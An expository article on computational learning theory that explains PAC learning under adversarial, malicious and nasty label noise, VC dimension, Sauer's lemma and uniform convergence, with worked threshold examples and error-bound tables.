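# Learning under Adversarial Label Noise: What Data Allow, What Computation Allows, and the Role of VC Dimension

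## What does it mean to learn when an adversary corrupts the labels?

Computational learning theory studies what a machine can learn from examples, how many examples it needs and how long the computation takes. Its simplest setting assumes that every example is correct. In the theory of adversarial label noise, some fraction of the examples carry wrong labels, and an imagined adversary who wants the learner to fail decides which ones. The adversary represents the worst case, so a guarantee that holds against it also holds against careless annotators or broken sensors that err at the same rate. Kearns and Li defended this worst-case view in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, arguing that hardware faults can corrupt data in unpredictable ways and that it is hard to justify assuming the errors have some convenient form.

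### Learning from clean examples

A labelled example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and a label y that is either 0 or 1. For example, an observer sees exam marks between 0 and 100, each labelled fail (0) or pass (1), and wants to work out the pass mark. The observer knows that the true rule has the form "pass if the mark is at least t" but does not know t. The concept class C is the set of all such rules. The true rule is the target c*, which in this example has a pass mark of 50. The marks are independent draws from a probability distribution D, which for simplicity is uniform between 0 and 100.

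From a sample of m examples the learner produces a hypothesis h, the rule it will use on new marks. The error of h is the probability that h and the target disagree on a fresh input:

err(h, c*) = Pr[h(x) ≠ c*(x)], with x drawn from D.

A hypothesis with pass mark 55 gives the wrong verdict on marks from 50 up to 55, so its error is 0.05.

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed the standard definition of success, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A PAC learner takes two numbers, ε and δ, and must output, with probability at least 1−δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. It must do this for every target in C and every distribution D. The definition allows a failure probability of δ because a random sample may be unrepresentative, and an error of ε because a finite sample cannot determine the pass mark exactly.

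With clean data, the exam problem is easy. The learner places its pass mark anywhere between the highest failing mark and the lowest passing one in the sample. The error exceeds ε only if the sample contains no mark in the stretch of probability ε just below 50, or none in the matching stretch just above. All m draws miss a given stretch with probability (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm), so the error exceeds ε with probability at most 2e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ once m reaches (1/ε) ln(2/δ). For an error of at most 0.05 with 99% confidence, 106 examples are enough.

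One wrong label can break this method. If a mark of 22 carries a pass while 37 and 46 carry fails, no pass mark fits the sample, and the learner has nothing to output. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, pointed out this weakness and replaced the demand for a perfect fit with a softer one: choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples. This is agreement maximisation, which much of the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Formally, the learner outputs a rule h in C that minimises

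(1/m) × (the number of examples i with h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ).

### What the adversary may do

Angluin and Laird studied random classification noise, a mild kind of corruption in which each label flips independently with probability η. This noise rate must be below 1/2. At 1/2 every label is a fair coin toss, and the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise* states that learning is then impossible, however much computing time is available.

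This noise is mild when η is below 1/2. A rule with true error e disagrees with a noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or if the rule is right and the label is wrong. The total probability is e(1−η) + (1−e)η = η + e(1−2η). This grows with e, so the target has the lowest expected disagreement of all rules. At η = 0.2, the true pass mark of 50 disagrees with 20% of the verdicts, and a pass mark of 70 disagrees with 32%. With enough examples, the learner can tell the two apart and make its error arbitrarily small.

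An adversary can destroy that ordering. Suppose the adversary also has a noise rate of 0.2 and relabels all marks from 50 up to 70 as fails. A pass mark of 70 now agrees with every verdict, while the true pass mark of 50 still disagrees with 20% of them. The data look exactly like clean data from an exam with a pass mark of 70, and the learner cannot tell the two cases apart however many examples it sees. A learner facing an adversary therefore cannot aim for arbitrarily small error. The usual goal is an error of some small multiple of η, plus an excess ε that shrinks as the sample grows.

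Four models of the adversary matter most, and they differ in what the adversary sees and what it may change.

The model just illustrated is called *adversarial label noise*, or agnostic noise. Before any data are drawn, the adversary fixes a corrupted labelling f that differs from c* on at most an η fraction of the distribution. The learner then receives independent examples (x, f(x)). The labelling may be random, so that a mark of 60, for example, is labelled a pass half the time.

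Under *nasty classification noise*, the adversary sees the whole sample before changing the labels of about ηm examples of its choice. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021) sets the budget at exactly ηm, rounded down, and equates the version that must commit in advance with the agnostic model. In a small sample, few marks may fall between 50 and 70, so an adversary that committed in advance to relabelling that range would change few labels, whereas one that had seen the sample could use its whole budget. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (2024) proves that the advantage of seeing the sample first is slight for fast algorithms.

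*Malicious noise* is the oldest of the four. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, extended his learning algorithms to tolerate a limited rate of errors, and Kearns and Li worked out the general theory. For each example independently, the adversary gets to supply any input and label it likes with probability η. Otherwise, the learner receives a correct example. Kearns and Li gave this adversary unlimited computing power and knowledge of the target, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. However, it cannot choose which examples it controls, and in the standard version it acts as the examples arrive, without knowing the later ones. In a variant called strong malicious noise, it first sees the full sample and which examples it controls.

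Under *nasty noise*, the adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, instead of a coin flip deciding for each one. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced this model in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999; journal version 2002). The adversary sees all m examples and replaces any it chooses with examples of its own. Its only constraint is that the number of replaced examples must follow the binomial distribution with parameters m and η, as it would if coin flips had selected them. Some papers call the same model strong contamination.

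The table applies each kind of noise to one sample of ten marks, with η = 0.2. Each row shows one permitted outcome, not necessarily the most damaging. Changes are in bold, and (70, 0) is an invented example with a mark of 70 and a fail.

| Mark | 4 | 13 | 22 | 37 | 46 | 53 | 72 | 78 | 85 | 94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random classification noise | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
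| Adversarial label noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nasty classification noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malicious noise | 0 | 0 | **(70, 0)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **(70, 0)** | 1 |
| Nasty noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **(77, 0)** | **(77, 0)** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random flips do no harm here. A pass mark between 46 and 53 disagrees with two examples and every other pass mark disagrees with more, so agreement maximisation still chooses a pass mark in the right gap. The adversary that committed to relabelling 50 to 70 can change only one label, because only one mark falls in that range. The nasty classification adversary flips the two passes nearest the boundary, and the resulting sample perfectly fits any pass mark above 72 and up to 78, so it shows no sign of tampering.

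In the malicious row, the coin selects the examples at 22 and 85. Neither is near the boundary, but the adversary may replace them with anything, and it chooses two invented fails at 70. The true pass mark now disagrees with two examples, while a pass mark just above 70 disagrees only with the genuine pass at 53, which this adversary cannot remove. The nasty adversary can remove that pass. It replaces the passes at 53 and 72 with two fails at 77, so only a pass mark between 77 and 78 fits every example.

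*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise explains that, roughly, a malicious adversary can only add bad examples to a clean sample, while a nasty one can also remove good examples.

Authors differ on what counts as noise. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, reserves "noise" for cases where chance decides which examples are open to tampering, and "poisoning" for attacks where the adversary has a budget and picks its own targets. By this definition, both nasty models are poisoning. Diochnos also defines *malicious classification noise*, in which coin flips select the examples and the adversary may change only their labels.

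### Two ways to measure success

Under adversarial label noise, a hypothesis h can be scored against either the target c* or the corrupted labelling f. The first score, err(h, c*), is the chance that h gets the true label wrong. The second, err(h, f), is the chance that h disagrees with the next label from the same corrupted source. Diochnos calls the first the risk and the second the disagreement rate.

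The two can never be far apart. Wherever h differs from c*, either h differs from f or f differs from c*. Adding up the probabilities gives the triangle inequality

err(h, c*) ≤ err(h, f) + err(f, c*) ≤ err(h, f) + η,

and the same argument with c* and f exchanged gives err(h, f) ≤ err(h, c*) + η. The scores therefore differ by at most η, but they can differ by all of it. When the adversary relabels the marks from 50 up to 70, a pass mark of 70 scores 0 against the corrupted labels and 0.2 against the truth, and a pass mark of 50 scores the reverse.

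A gap of η is as large as the quantity under study, and results in this field look contradictory to a reader who misses it. The main example is agreement maximisation. The target disagrees with f on at most an η fraction of inputs, so with a large enough sample the best-fitting rule in C has err(h, f) of at most about η. The triangle inequality then allows err(h, c*) to reach about 2η. An adversary can cause this by relabelling the marks from 70 up to 90 as fails and leaving those from 50 up to 70 alone. The target pass mark of 50 and a pass mark of 90 then each disagree with 20% of the labels, and every other pass mark disagrees with more. Agreement maximisation may return either, and if it returns 90, its hypothesis is wrong about 40% of all candidates.

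One author can thus report an error of η and another an error of 2η for the same algorithm on the same data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) separates the two conventions. Agreement maximisation has the best possible error against the corrupted labels, about η, while the best error that any fixed rule can guarantee in general against c* is 2η.

Kearns, Schapire and Sellie scored against f in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* (1994) because they had dropped the assumption that the truth belongs to any known class. They took the word "agnostic" from a root meaning "not known", since the designer of the algorithm gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. If the true rule may be anything, closeness to a target in C is the wrong standard. Their learner must instead achieve a disagreement rate of at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest rate achieved by any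 rule in a chosen comparison class. They built on David Haussler's 1992 framework, which dealt with the number of examples such learning needs but not computing time.

The agnostic model and adversarial label noise are two ways of describing the same data. Labels that follow a simple rule except for an η fraction of corruption can also be treated as a complicated truth that some simple rule matches on all but an opt fraction of inputs. Because the adversary can corrupt at most an η fraction of labels, opt is at most η. It may be lower, as in the example with a false pass mark of 70, where opt is zero. Malicious and nasty adversaries change inputs as well as labels, so there may be no single corrupted labelling of the original inputs to measure error against. Work on those models instead measures error against c* on clean inputs from D.

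### What counts as a learner, and as a fast one

Whether a class is learnable under noise also depends on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of C, here a single pass mark. Agreement maximisation is proper by definition. An improper learner may return any rule that a computer can evaluate quickly, such as a majority vote among several pass marks. The rule must be quick to evaluate because otherwise a learner could return the raw sample with an instruction to search for the best rule for each prediction. Kearns and Li remarked that an efficiency requirement would then be vacuous.

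The output may also be a randomised hypothesis, which predicts each label with a stated probability. For the exam, one such hypothesis predicts a fail for every mark below 50, a pass for every mark from 90 up, and either result with equal probability in between. If the true pass mark is 50, its error is 0.2, because 40% of marks fall in the middle range and it mislabels half of them on average. A randomised learner, by contrast, makes random choices during its search but may still output a fixed rule. The distinction matters because the 2η barrier applies only to fixed rules, and Blanc's randomised hypotheses get below it.

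A distribution-free learner must succeed for every distribution D, as in Valiant's definition, while a fixed-distribution learner needs to succeed for only one, which may be known in advance. The most common choice is the uniform distribution over strings of n bits. Fixing the distribution can make learning much easier. Diochnos notes that a distribution-free impossibility proof may rest on one artificial distribution built to defeat the learner, and such a proof does not rule out learning under a natural distribution.

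An efficient learner runs in time polynomial in the number of input variables n, in 1/ε, and in either 1/δ or log(1/δ), depending on the convention. On clean data the two conventions are equivalent, because the learner can run several times on separate batches of examples and use a further batch to pick a good result. Under nasty noise this procedure can fail, because an adversary that sees everything can coordinate its changes across the batches. Blanc and colleagues found a different procedure that restores the log(1/δ) dependence.

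For exam marks, agreement maximisation is efficient because the learner can sort the m marks and try one pass mark in each of the m + 1 gaps. Larger classes can have too many rules to try. Suppose each candidate takes n modules and passes overall by passing at least one module on a hidden list. There are 2ⁿ possible lists, so with 100 modules a learner that tried every list would have to test about 10³⁰ rules. Some papers set this difficulty aside by giving the algorithm an ERM oracle, an imagined subroutine that maximises agreement in one step, and counting how often the algorithm calls it.

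We can ask what the data allow and what a learner can achieve in reasonable time. Kearns and Li already separated these questions by defining two quantities for each class: the largest malicious noise rate that any algorithm can tolerate, and the largest that a polynomial-time algorithm can tolerate. Blanc and colleagues remark that the answer to the first question is well known and simple. Brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most examples is "an effective (though typically computationally inefficient) algorithm", and it reaches an error proportional to η under both malicious and nasty noise. This holds for every class that is learnable from clean data, which means every class of finite VC dimension, a measure of how many inputs a class can label in every possible way. The answer to the second question depends on the class, the distribution and the kind of hypothesis allowed.

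## What is VC dimension, and why does it decide what can be learned without noise?

The number of rules in a class is a poor guide to how many examples a learner needs. Infinitely many pass marks lie between 0 and 100, yet 106 clean examples are enough to find a good one, because most pass marks are interchangeable on any given sample. Ten different exam marks divide the scale into eleven intervals, and all the pass marks within one interval label those ten exam marks the same way. The infinite class therefore produces only 11 labellings of the ten marks, out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ones.

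VC dimension quantifies this observation. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who counted the labellings a class can produce in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (1971). They used the count to show when the frequencies in a sample approach the true probabilities for all events in a class at once.

### Shattering

A class C *shatters* a finite set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those inputs, some rule in C produces that assignment. The VC dimension d of C is the size of the largest set that C shatters. If C shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite. To prove that a class has dimension d, we find one set of d inputs that it shatters and show that it shatters no set of d + 1 inputs.

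Pass marks shatter the single mark 60, because 60 passes when the pass mark is 50 and fails when it is 70. They cannot shatter any pair of marks, such as 40 and 60, because the lower mark never passes when the higher one fails. Thresholds therefore have d = 1.

Now suppose the rule accepts all values between a lower and an upper limit. Such intervals shatter any two points, because an interval can cover both, either one or neither. With three points, an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so d = 2. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), extend this result to unions of up to s intervals, which have d = 2s. These unions cannot shatter 2s + 1 points, because the alternating labelling 1, 0, 1, …, 1 would need s + 1 intervals. If the class allows any finite number of intervals, it shatters every finite set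 of points, so its dimension is infinite.

A halfspace labels each input according to which side of a hyperplane it lies on. In the plane, the hyperplane is a line, and halfspaces can shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them.

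In n dimensions, halfspaces have d = n + 1. They shatter the origin together with the n points that have a single coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Let y₀ be the label wanted at the origin and yᵢ the label wanted at the i-th of the other points. The halfspace that outputs 1 when

(y₀ − 1/2) + (y₁ − y₀)x₁ + … + (yₙ − y₀)xₙ > 0

gives every point its label, because the left side equals y₀ − 1/2 at the origin and yᵢ − 1/2 at the i-th point. For the upper limit, Radon's theorem guarantees that any n + 2 points split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (The convex hull of a group is the smallest convex region containing it.) A hyperplane that separated the groups would also separate their hulls, which is impossible when the hulls share a point.

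A *conjunction of literals* is a rule that accepts a string of n bits if the string meets every requirement on a list. Each requirement, called a literal, fixes one bit as 1 or as 0. Conjunctions shatter the set of n strings that each contain exactly one 0, because a conjunction can reject any chosen group of these strings and accept the rest by requiring a 1 in each position where a string in the group has its 0.

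Conjunctions cannot shatter any set of n + 1 strings when n is at least 2. If they did, then for each string some conjunction would reject it and accept all the others. That conjunction must contain a literal that is false on this string and true on the rest. This gives n + 1 literals on only n bits, so two of them concern the same bit. These two literals are false on different strings, so one requires the bit to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0. Any third string would have to satisfy both, which is impossible. Conjunctions therefore have d = n.

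A *parity* outputs 1 if the number of ones among certain chosen bits is odd. Parities on n bits also have d = n. They can produce every labelling of the n strings that contain a single 1, because a parity labels such a string 1 exactly when its 1 falls on a chosen bit. Only 2ⁿ parities exist, too few to produce all 2ⁿ⁺¹ labellings of n + 1 strings.

The same counting shows that a finite class C has dimension at most log₂|C|, where |C| is the number of rules in it. The dimension can be much smaller. Vempala (2023), in *PAC Learning*, counts 3ⁿ conjunctions, so the bound is about 1.58n, while the dimension is n. The gap is wider for halfspaces on n-bit strings. Blumer and colleagues cite a count between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²), so the logarithm grows like n² while the dimension is at most n + 1.

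The number of parameters doesn't reliably give the VC dimension either. It does for thresholds, which have one parameter and dimension 1, and for intervals, which have two parameters and dimension 2. But *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives a class with one parameter and infinite dimension. Its rules label a number x as 1 when sin(θx) is positive. For every n, there is a set of n points for which any labelling can be matched by choosing a suitable frequency θ.

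### Few labellings beyond the dimension

Let Π(m) be the largest number of labellings that C produces on any set of m inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis called this the growth function. Up to m = d it equals 2ᵐ, by the definition of d. Above d, the class must miss at least one labelling of every set, and Sauer's lemma shows that it soon misses nearly all of them:

Π(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d for m ≥ d ≥ 1,

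where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m, and e ≈ 2.718. For d = 3, the dimension of halfspaces in the plane, and m = 100, the sum is 166,751 and the simpler bound on the right is about 744,000. A hundred points have 2¹⁰⁰ conceivable labellings, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰.

The proof removes one input x and counts the labellings of the remaining m − 1. Each extends to x in one or two ways, so the total for m inputs is the number of these labellings plus the number that extend in both ways. By induction, the first number is at most the sum for m − 1 inputs and dimension d. The labellings that extend in both ways form a class of dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter a set, C shatters that set with x added. By induction again, their number is at most the sum for m − 1 inputs and dimension d − 1. Adding the two sums with Pascal's rule, C(m−1, i) + C(m−1, i−1) = C(m, i),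 gives the sum for m inputs and dimension d.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a slightly weaker form, with d + 1 as the exponent of m. Norbert Sauer, and independently Saharon Shelah with Micha Perles, found the sharp version. Both forms imply that the growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or stays below a polynomial in m.

### Uniform convergence

For a single rule chosen in advance, the error measured on a large sample is close to the true error, just as the share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin is close to half. However, a learner chooses its rule after seeing the sample, so the measured error can be far below the true error. Suppose half of all candidates pass, and the learner may use any finite union of intervals. It could draw a tiny interval around each passing mark in the sample and predict that everyone else fails. This rule has zero error on the sample but a true error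 close to 50%.

*Uniform convergence* rules out such accidents. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the measured error of every rule in C is simultaneously within ε of its true error. With clean labels, a learner can then return any rule in C that fits the whole sample, because its measured error is zero and its true error is therefore at most ε.

For a finite class, the proof takes two steps, which Blum and Sharma (2025), in *Machine Learning for Algorithm Design*, set out in full. Fix one rule and score each example 1 if the rule gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The measured error is the average of m independent scores, and its expected value is the true error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that such an average strays:

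Pr[measured and true error differ by more than ε] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

The second step is a union bound: the probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that any rule in C strays is therefore at most 2|C|e^(−2mε²), which falls to δ once

m ≥ (1/(2ε²)) ln(2|C|/δ).

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class. At ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, checking one rule takes 1,060 examples, checking all 101 whole-number pass marks from 0 to 100 takes 1,983, and checking all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible lists of 100 modules takes 14,923. The argument requires the examples to be independent but doesn't require the labels to be correct, so it also holds for a corrupted labelling fixed in advance.

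For an infinite class, the formula gives an infinite number of examples. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by imagining a second sample of m examples that exists only in the proof.

Suppose some rule's measured error on the first sample differs from its true error by more than ε. The second sample is independent of the first, so if m ≥ 2/ε², the rule's measured error on the second sample is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. In that case, the rule's two measured errors differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some rule's measured error on the first sample is off by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some rule's measured errors on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

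This second event depends only on mistakes on 2m particular examples, not on true errors. Rules that label those 2m inputs the same way make the same mistakes on them, so the proof has at most Π(2m) cases, however many rules C contains.

In each case, picture the 2m examples as a pack of cards with the mistakes marked. Since all the examples are independent draws from the same source, shuffling the pack and dealing it into two halves leaves the probabilities unchanged. A random deal usually spreads the marked cards almost evenly. The chance that the two mistake rates differ by ε/2 or more is at most 2e^(−ε²m/8). A union bound over the cases, with the factor of two from the first step, gives

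Pr[some rule's measured and true errors differ by more than ε] ≤ 4 Π(2m) e^(−ε²m/8).

If d is infinite, Π(2m) equals 2²ᵐ, which grows faster than the exponential factor shrinks, so the bound is useless. When d is finite, Π(2m) is at most polynomial in m by Sauer's lemma, so the bound shrinks to zero as m grows.

The constants are crude. For pass marks, Π(2m) = 2m + 1, and at ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence the bound asks for about 56,400 examples. The second-sample argument leads to a sample size of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε², the form that Kanade (2017) states in *Agnostic Learning*. A finer analysis removes the factor log(1/ε). In the version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give, uniform convergence holds once m is of order

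(d + log(1/δ))/ε²,

and no smaller order is enough. Doubling a large dimension therefore roughly doubles the number of examples, and halving ε quadruples it.

### Why a learner cannot do without finite dimension

Suppose C shatters a set of 2m inputs. Let D be uniform on that set, and choose the target by tossing a fair coin for the label of each input. However the coins land, some rule in C matches the resulting labels, so the target can always be taken from C.

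A sample of m examples contains at most m of the inputs. The labels of the others depend on coin tosses independent of everything the learner has seen, so any prediction for them is wrong with probability 1/2. These unseen inputs make up at least half of the distribution, so the learner's error is at least 1/4 on average. Since this average is over all possible targets, the learner's average error must be at least 1/4 for at least one of them. Blumer and colleagues prove more generally that after m examples from a shattered set of size d, the average error for some target is at least (d − m)/(2d).

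Because the error never exceeds 1, an average of 1/4 means it is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If d is infinite, C shatters a set of size 2m for every m, so no sample size guarantees an error below 1/8 with more than 6/7 confidence. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing time or outputs an improper or randomised hypothesis.

The distribution in this proof changes with m, so the proof shows only that when the dimension is infinite, no single sample size works for every target and every distribution. A learner may still succeed under weaker demands. For example, Blumer and colleagues describe a practical algorithm that learns finite unions of intervals, using a sample size that grows with the number of intervals in the target. A target with three thousand intervals needs many more examples than one with three, so no fixed number of examples is enough for the whole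 class.

### The equivalence theorem

Together, the two directions give the theorem of Blumer and colleagues that a concept class is PAC learnable under every distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The theorem connected Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work to Valiant's model. When the VC dimension is finite, every learner that returns a rule in C consistent with the sample succeeds. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's version of the theorem includes that finite VC dimension is also equivalent to learnability from arbitrarily labelled data.

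For clean labels, Blumer and colleagues sharpened the second-sample argument. The only dangerous rules are those with true error above ε that make no mistake on the first sample. Such a rule makes at least εm/2 mistakes on the second sample with probability at least 1/2. A random deal of the pooled examples puts r mistakes all in the second half with probability at most 2^(−r), because each successive mistake has at most an even chance of joining the earlier ones there. The chance that any dangerous rule survives is then at most

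2 Π(2m) 2^(−εm/2).

The exponent now contains ε instead of ε², so learning from clean data takes fewer examples when ε is small. A sufficient number is the larger of (4/ε) log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε). At ε = 0.05 and 99% confidence, this is 1,284 examples for thresholds and 14,120 for halfspaces in ten dimensions. Blumer and colleagues also show that every learner needs a number of examples at least proportional to d, so the dimension determines how many examples learning takes as well as whether it is possible.

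The proof that finite VC dimension implies learnability requires certain sets of samples to have well-defined probabilities. Virtually every class used in machine learning meets this condition. Campos, Fernandes and Rodrigues (2026) proved in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One* that without this condition, the guarantee for every consistent learner can fail even when d = 1.

The theorem covers the number of examples needed, but not the computing time. The learner in its proof orders all the rules in C and returns the first that fits the sample, which a computer may be unable to do. Blumer and colleagues prove separately that a fast proper learner exists exactly when d grows at most polynomially in n and a fast algorithm, possibly randomised, can find a rule in C that fits the sample. Halfspaces meet these conditions because linear programming finds a separating hyperplane. Parities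 also meet them, by Gaussian elimination, although Kanade notes that learning parities from randomly flipped labels is widely believed to be hard.

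## Why does choosing the rule that agrees with the most examples work despite the noise?

The target fits most of a corrupted sample, even when no rule fits all of it, because the target disagrees only with examples that the adversary has changed. Agreement maximisation returns the rule with the fewest disagreements, so that rule fits the sample at least as well as the target does. A rule far from the target cannot fit that well unless the adversary corrupts a large part of the sample.

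Suppose 100 candidates have marks spread evenly between 0 and 100, the true pass mark is 50, and the adversary flips ten verdicts. The true pass mark then disagrees with ten verdicts. A pass mark of 80 is wrong about the 30 candidates with marks between 50 and 80. Even if the adversary uses all ten flips to turn those passes into fails, a pass mark of 80 still disagrees with the other 20, which is more than the true pass mark does. A pass mark of 65 is wrong about only 15 candidates, so ten flips among them leave it with five disagreements, fewer than the true pass mark has. The break-even point is a pass mark of 70, which is wrong about 20 candidates and, after ten such flips, ties with the true pass mark at ten disagreements each.

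Each flipped label in the region where a wrong rule differs from the target removes one disagreement from the wrong rule and adds one to the target. The adversary must therefore flip at least half the labels in that region before the wrong rule agrees with as many examples as the target does. If it can flip only a fraction η of all labels, it can succeed only when the region holds at most a fraction 2η of the examples. A full proof must also account for random variation in the sample, and for adversaries that see the sample before corrupting it or replace inputs as well as labels.

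### An adversary that commits in advance

Under adversarial label noise, the learner receives independent examples (x, f(x)), where the corrupted labelling f differs from the target c* with probability at most η. Suppose C has finite VC dimension and the sample is large enough for uniform convergence with accuracy ε. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in C disagrees with f on the sample at a rate within ε of its true disagreement rate. This holds despite the incorrect labels because the examples are still drawn independently from the same distribution.

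Let h be the rule that agreement maximisation returns, and write dis(h) for the fraction of the sample with which h disagrees. Then

err(h, f) ≤ dis(h) + ε ≤ dis(c*) + ε ≤ err(c*, f) + 2ε ≤ η + 2ε.

Uniform convergence gives the first and third inequalities. The second holds because no rule in C has fewer disagreements than h, and the last is the definition of the noise rate. To measure the error against the target instead, we add the distance between f and c*:

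err(h, c*) ≤ err(h, f) + η ≤ 2η + 2ε.

Only the first inequality needs finite VC dimension, because the learner chooses h after seeing the sample. The target c* does not depend on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule is enough to bound dis(c*).

The noise rate appears only in the last step of the first chain of inequalities. If we replace c* with the rule in C closest to f, the same chain gives err(h, f) ≤ opt + 2ε, which is the guarantee required for agnostic learning.

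### An adversary that sees the data

Malicious and nasty adversaries can study the genuine examples before inventing their own. The sample the learner receives is then no longer a set of independent draws from one source, so the argument above does not apply. An adversary might also search the genuine examples for a bad rule that happens to fit them unusually well, and add examples that steer the learner towards it.

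Uniform convergence removes this danger because it covers every rule in C at once. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the genuine examples, no rule in C has an error on them more than ε below its true error, so even an adversary with unlimited computing time cannot find such a rule. The proof requires only a set of genuine examples that the adversary did not help select, and this set differs between the two models.

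Under malicious noise, coin flips decide which examples the adversary controls, and the coins take no account of what the examples contain. Suppose the adversary controls k of the m examples. The other m − k are independent draws from D with correct labels, so uniform convergence applies to them. The target disagrees with at most the k examples that the adversary supplied, and h has no more disagreements than the target. Even if all of these fall on genuine examples, h is wrong on at most k of the m − k, which gives

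err(h, c*) ≤ k/(m − k) + ε.

In a large sample, k/m is close to η, so the bound approaches η/(1 − η). The same proof also works for strong malicious noise, where the adversary sees the whole sample before acting, because coin flips still decide which examples the adversary controls.

Under nasty noise, the surviving genuine examples can be badly unrepresentative. For example, the adversary could discard every mark from 50 up to 60. A pass mark of 60 would then fit all the survivors but be wrong about 10% of candidates. The proof therefore applies uniform convergence to the original sample of m examples, before the adversary changed it. The learner never sees that sample, but we can still bound the number of mistakes h would make on it.

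If the adversary replaces k examples, the target disagrees with at most k examples in the received sample, and so does h. This means that h is wrong on at most k of the surviving originals. It may also be wrong on all k originals that the adversary removed. Its mistakes on the original sample therefore number at most 2k, and

err(h, c*) ≤ 2k/m + ε,

which approaches 2η + ε in a large sample. One η comes from the disagreements that h is allowed on the received sample, and the other comes from the examples that went missing. The same count works for nasty classification noise, where the adversary hides k correct labels instead of k whole examples.

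Bshouty and colleagues proved that a learner can reach any error above 2η for every class of finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed is polynomial in the usual parameters, but it grows as the required error approaches 2η. If the required error is 2η + g, then in the derivation above the gap g must cover both the inaccuracy of uniform convergence and any excess of k/m over η. A sample of order (d + log(1/δ))/g² keeps both small enough, so halving g takes about four times as many examples.

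Blanc gives the same error guarantees for agreement maximisation, η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise, and notes that no learner that returns a fixed rule can improve on either in general. Guessing by tossing a fair coin has an error of 1/2, so the nasty-noise guarantee beats guessing only when η is below 1/4, and the malicious-noise guarantee only when η is below 1/3.

### A worked example

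Suppose C contains 1,000 rules, and we want uniform convergence with accuracy 0.05 and 95% confidence. The formula for finite classes asks for

(1/(2 × 0.05²)) × ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) = 200 × ln 40,000 ≈ 2,119.3

examples, so 2,120 are enough. At a noise rate of 0.1, the adversary corrupts 212 of them on average.

The table below compares rules of different quality with the target. To isolate the adversary's effect, it assumes that exactly 212 examples are corrupt and that every rule's error on genuine examples equals its true error. In each row, the adversary uses all 212 corruptions to help that one rule. It changes labels where the rule is wrong or, under nasty noise, replaces examples that the rule gets wrong with examples that only the target gets wrong. Under malicious noise, it can add misleading examples but can't choose which genuine ones to remove.

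| True error of the rule | Disagreements under label noise or nasty noise | Disagreements under malicious noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 212 | 212 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 191 |
| 0.15 | 106 | 286 |
| 0.20 | 212 | 382 |
| 0.30 | 424 | 572 |

Under label noise or nasty noise, a rule with an error of 0.15 can beat the target by disagreeing with 106 examples while the target disagrees with 212. A rule with an error of 0.20 can only tie with the target, and one with an error of 0.30 loses by a wide margin. Under malicious noise, the rule with an error of 0.15 loses because it is wrong on 286 genuine examples that the adversary cannot remove. The break-even error, at which a rule can only tie with the target, is 1/9 under malicious noise, or about 0.111.

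In a real sample, a rule's error on the genuine examples may differ from its true error by up to 0.05, and slightly more under malicious noise, where only about 1,908 genuine examples remain. The number of corrupt examples also varies, but it exceeds 250 in fewer than 1% of samples. The next table gives the resulting guarantees.

| Noise model and measure of error | Limit for very large samples | 2,120 examples, 212 corrupt | 2,120 examples, 250 corrupt |
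|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial label noise, against the corrupted labels | η = 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.168 |
| Adversarial label noise, against the target | 2η = 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| Nasty noise, with or without changes to inputs | 2η = 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.286 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 0.111 | 0.164 | 0.187 |

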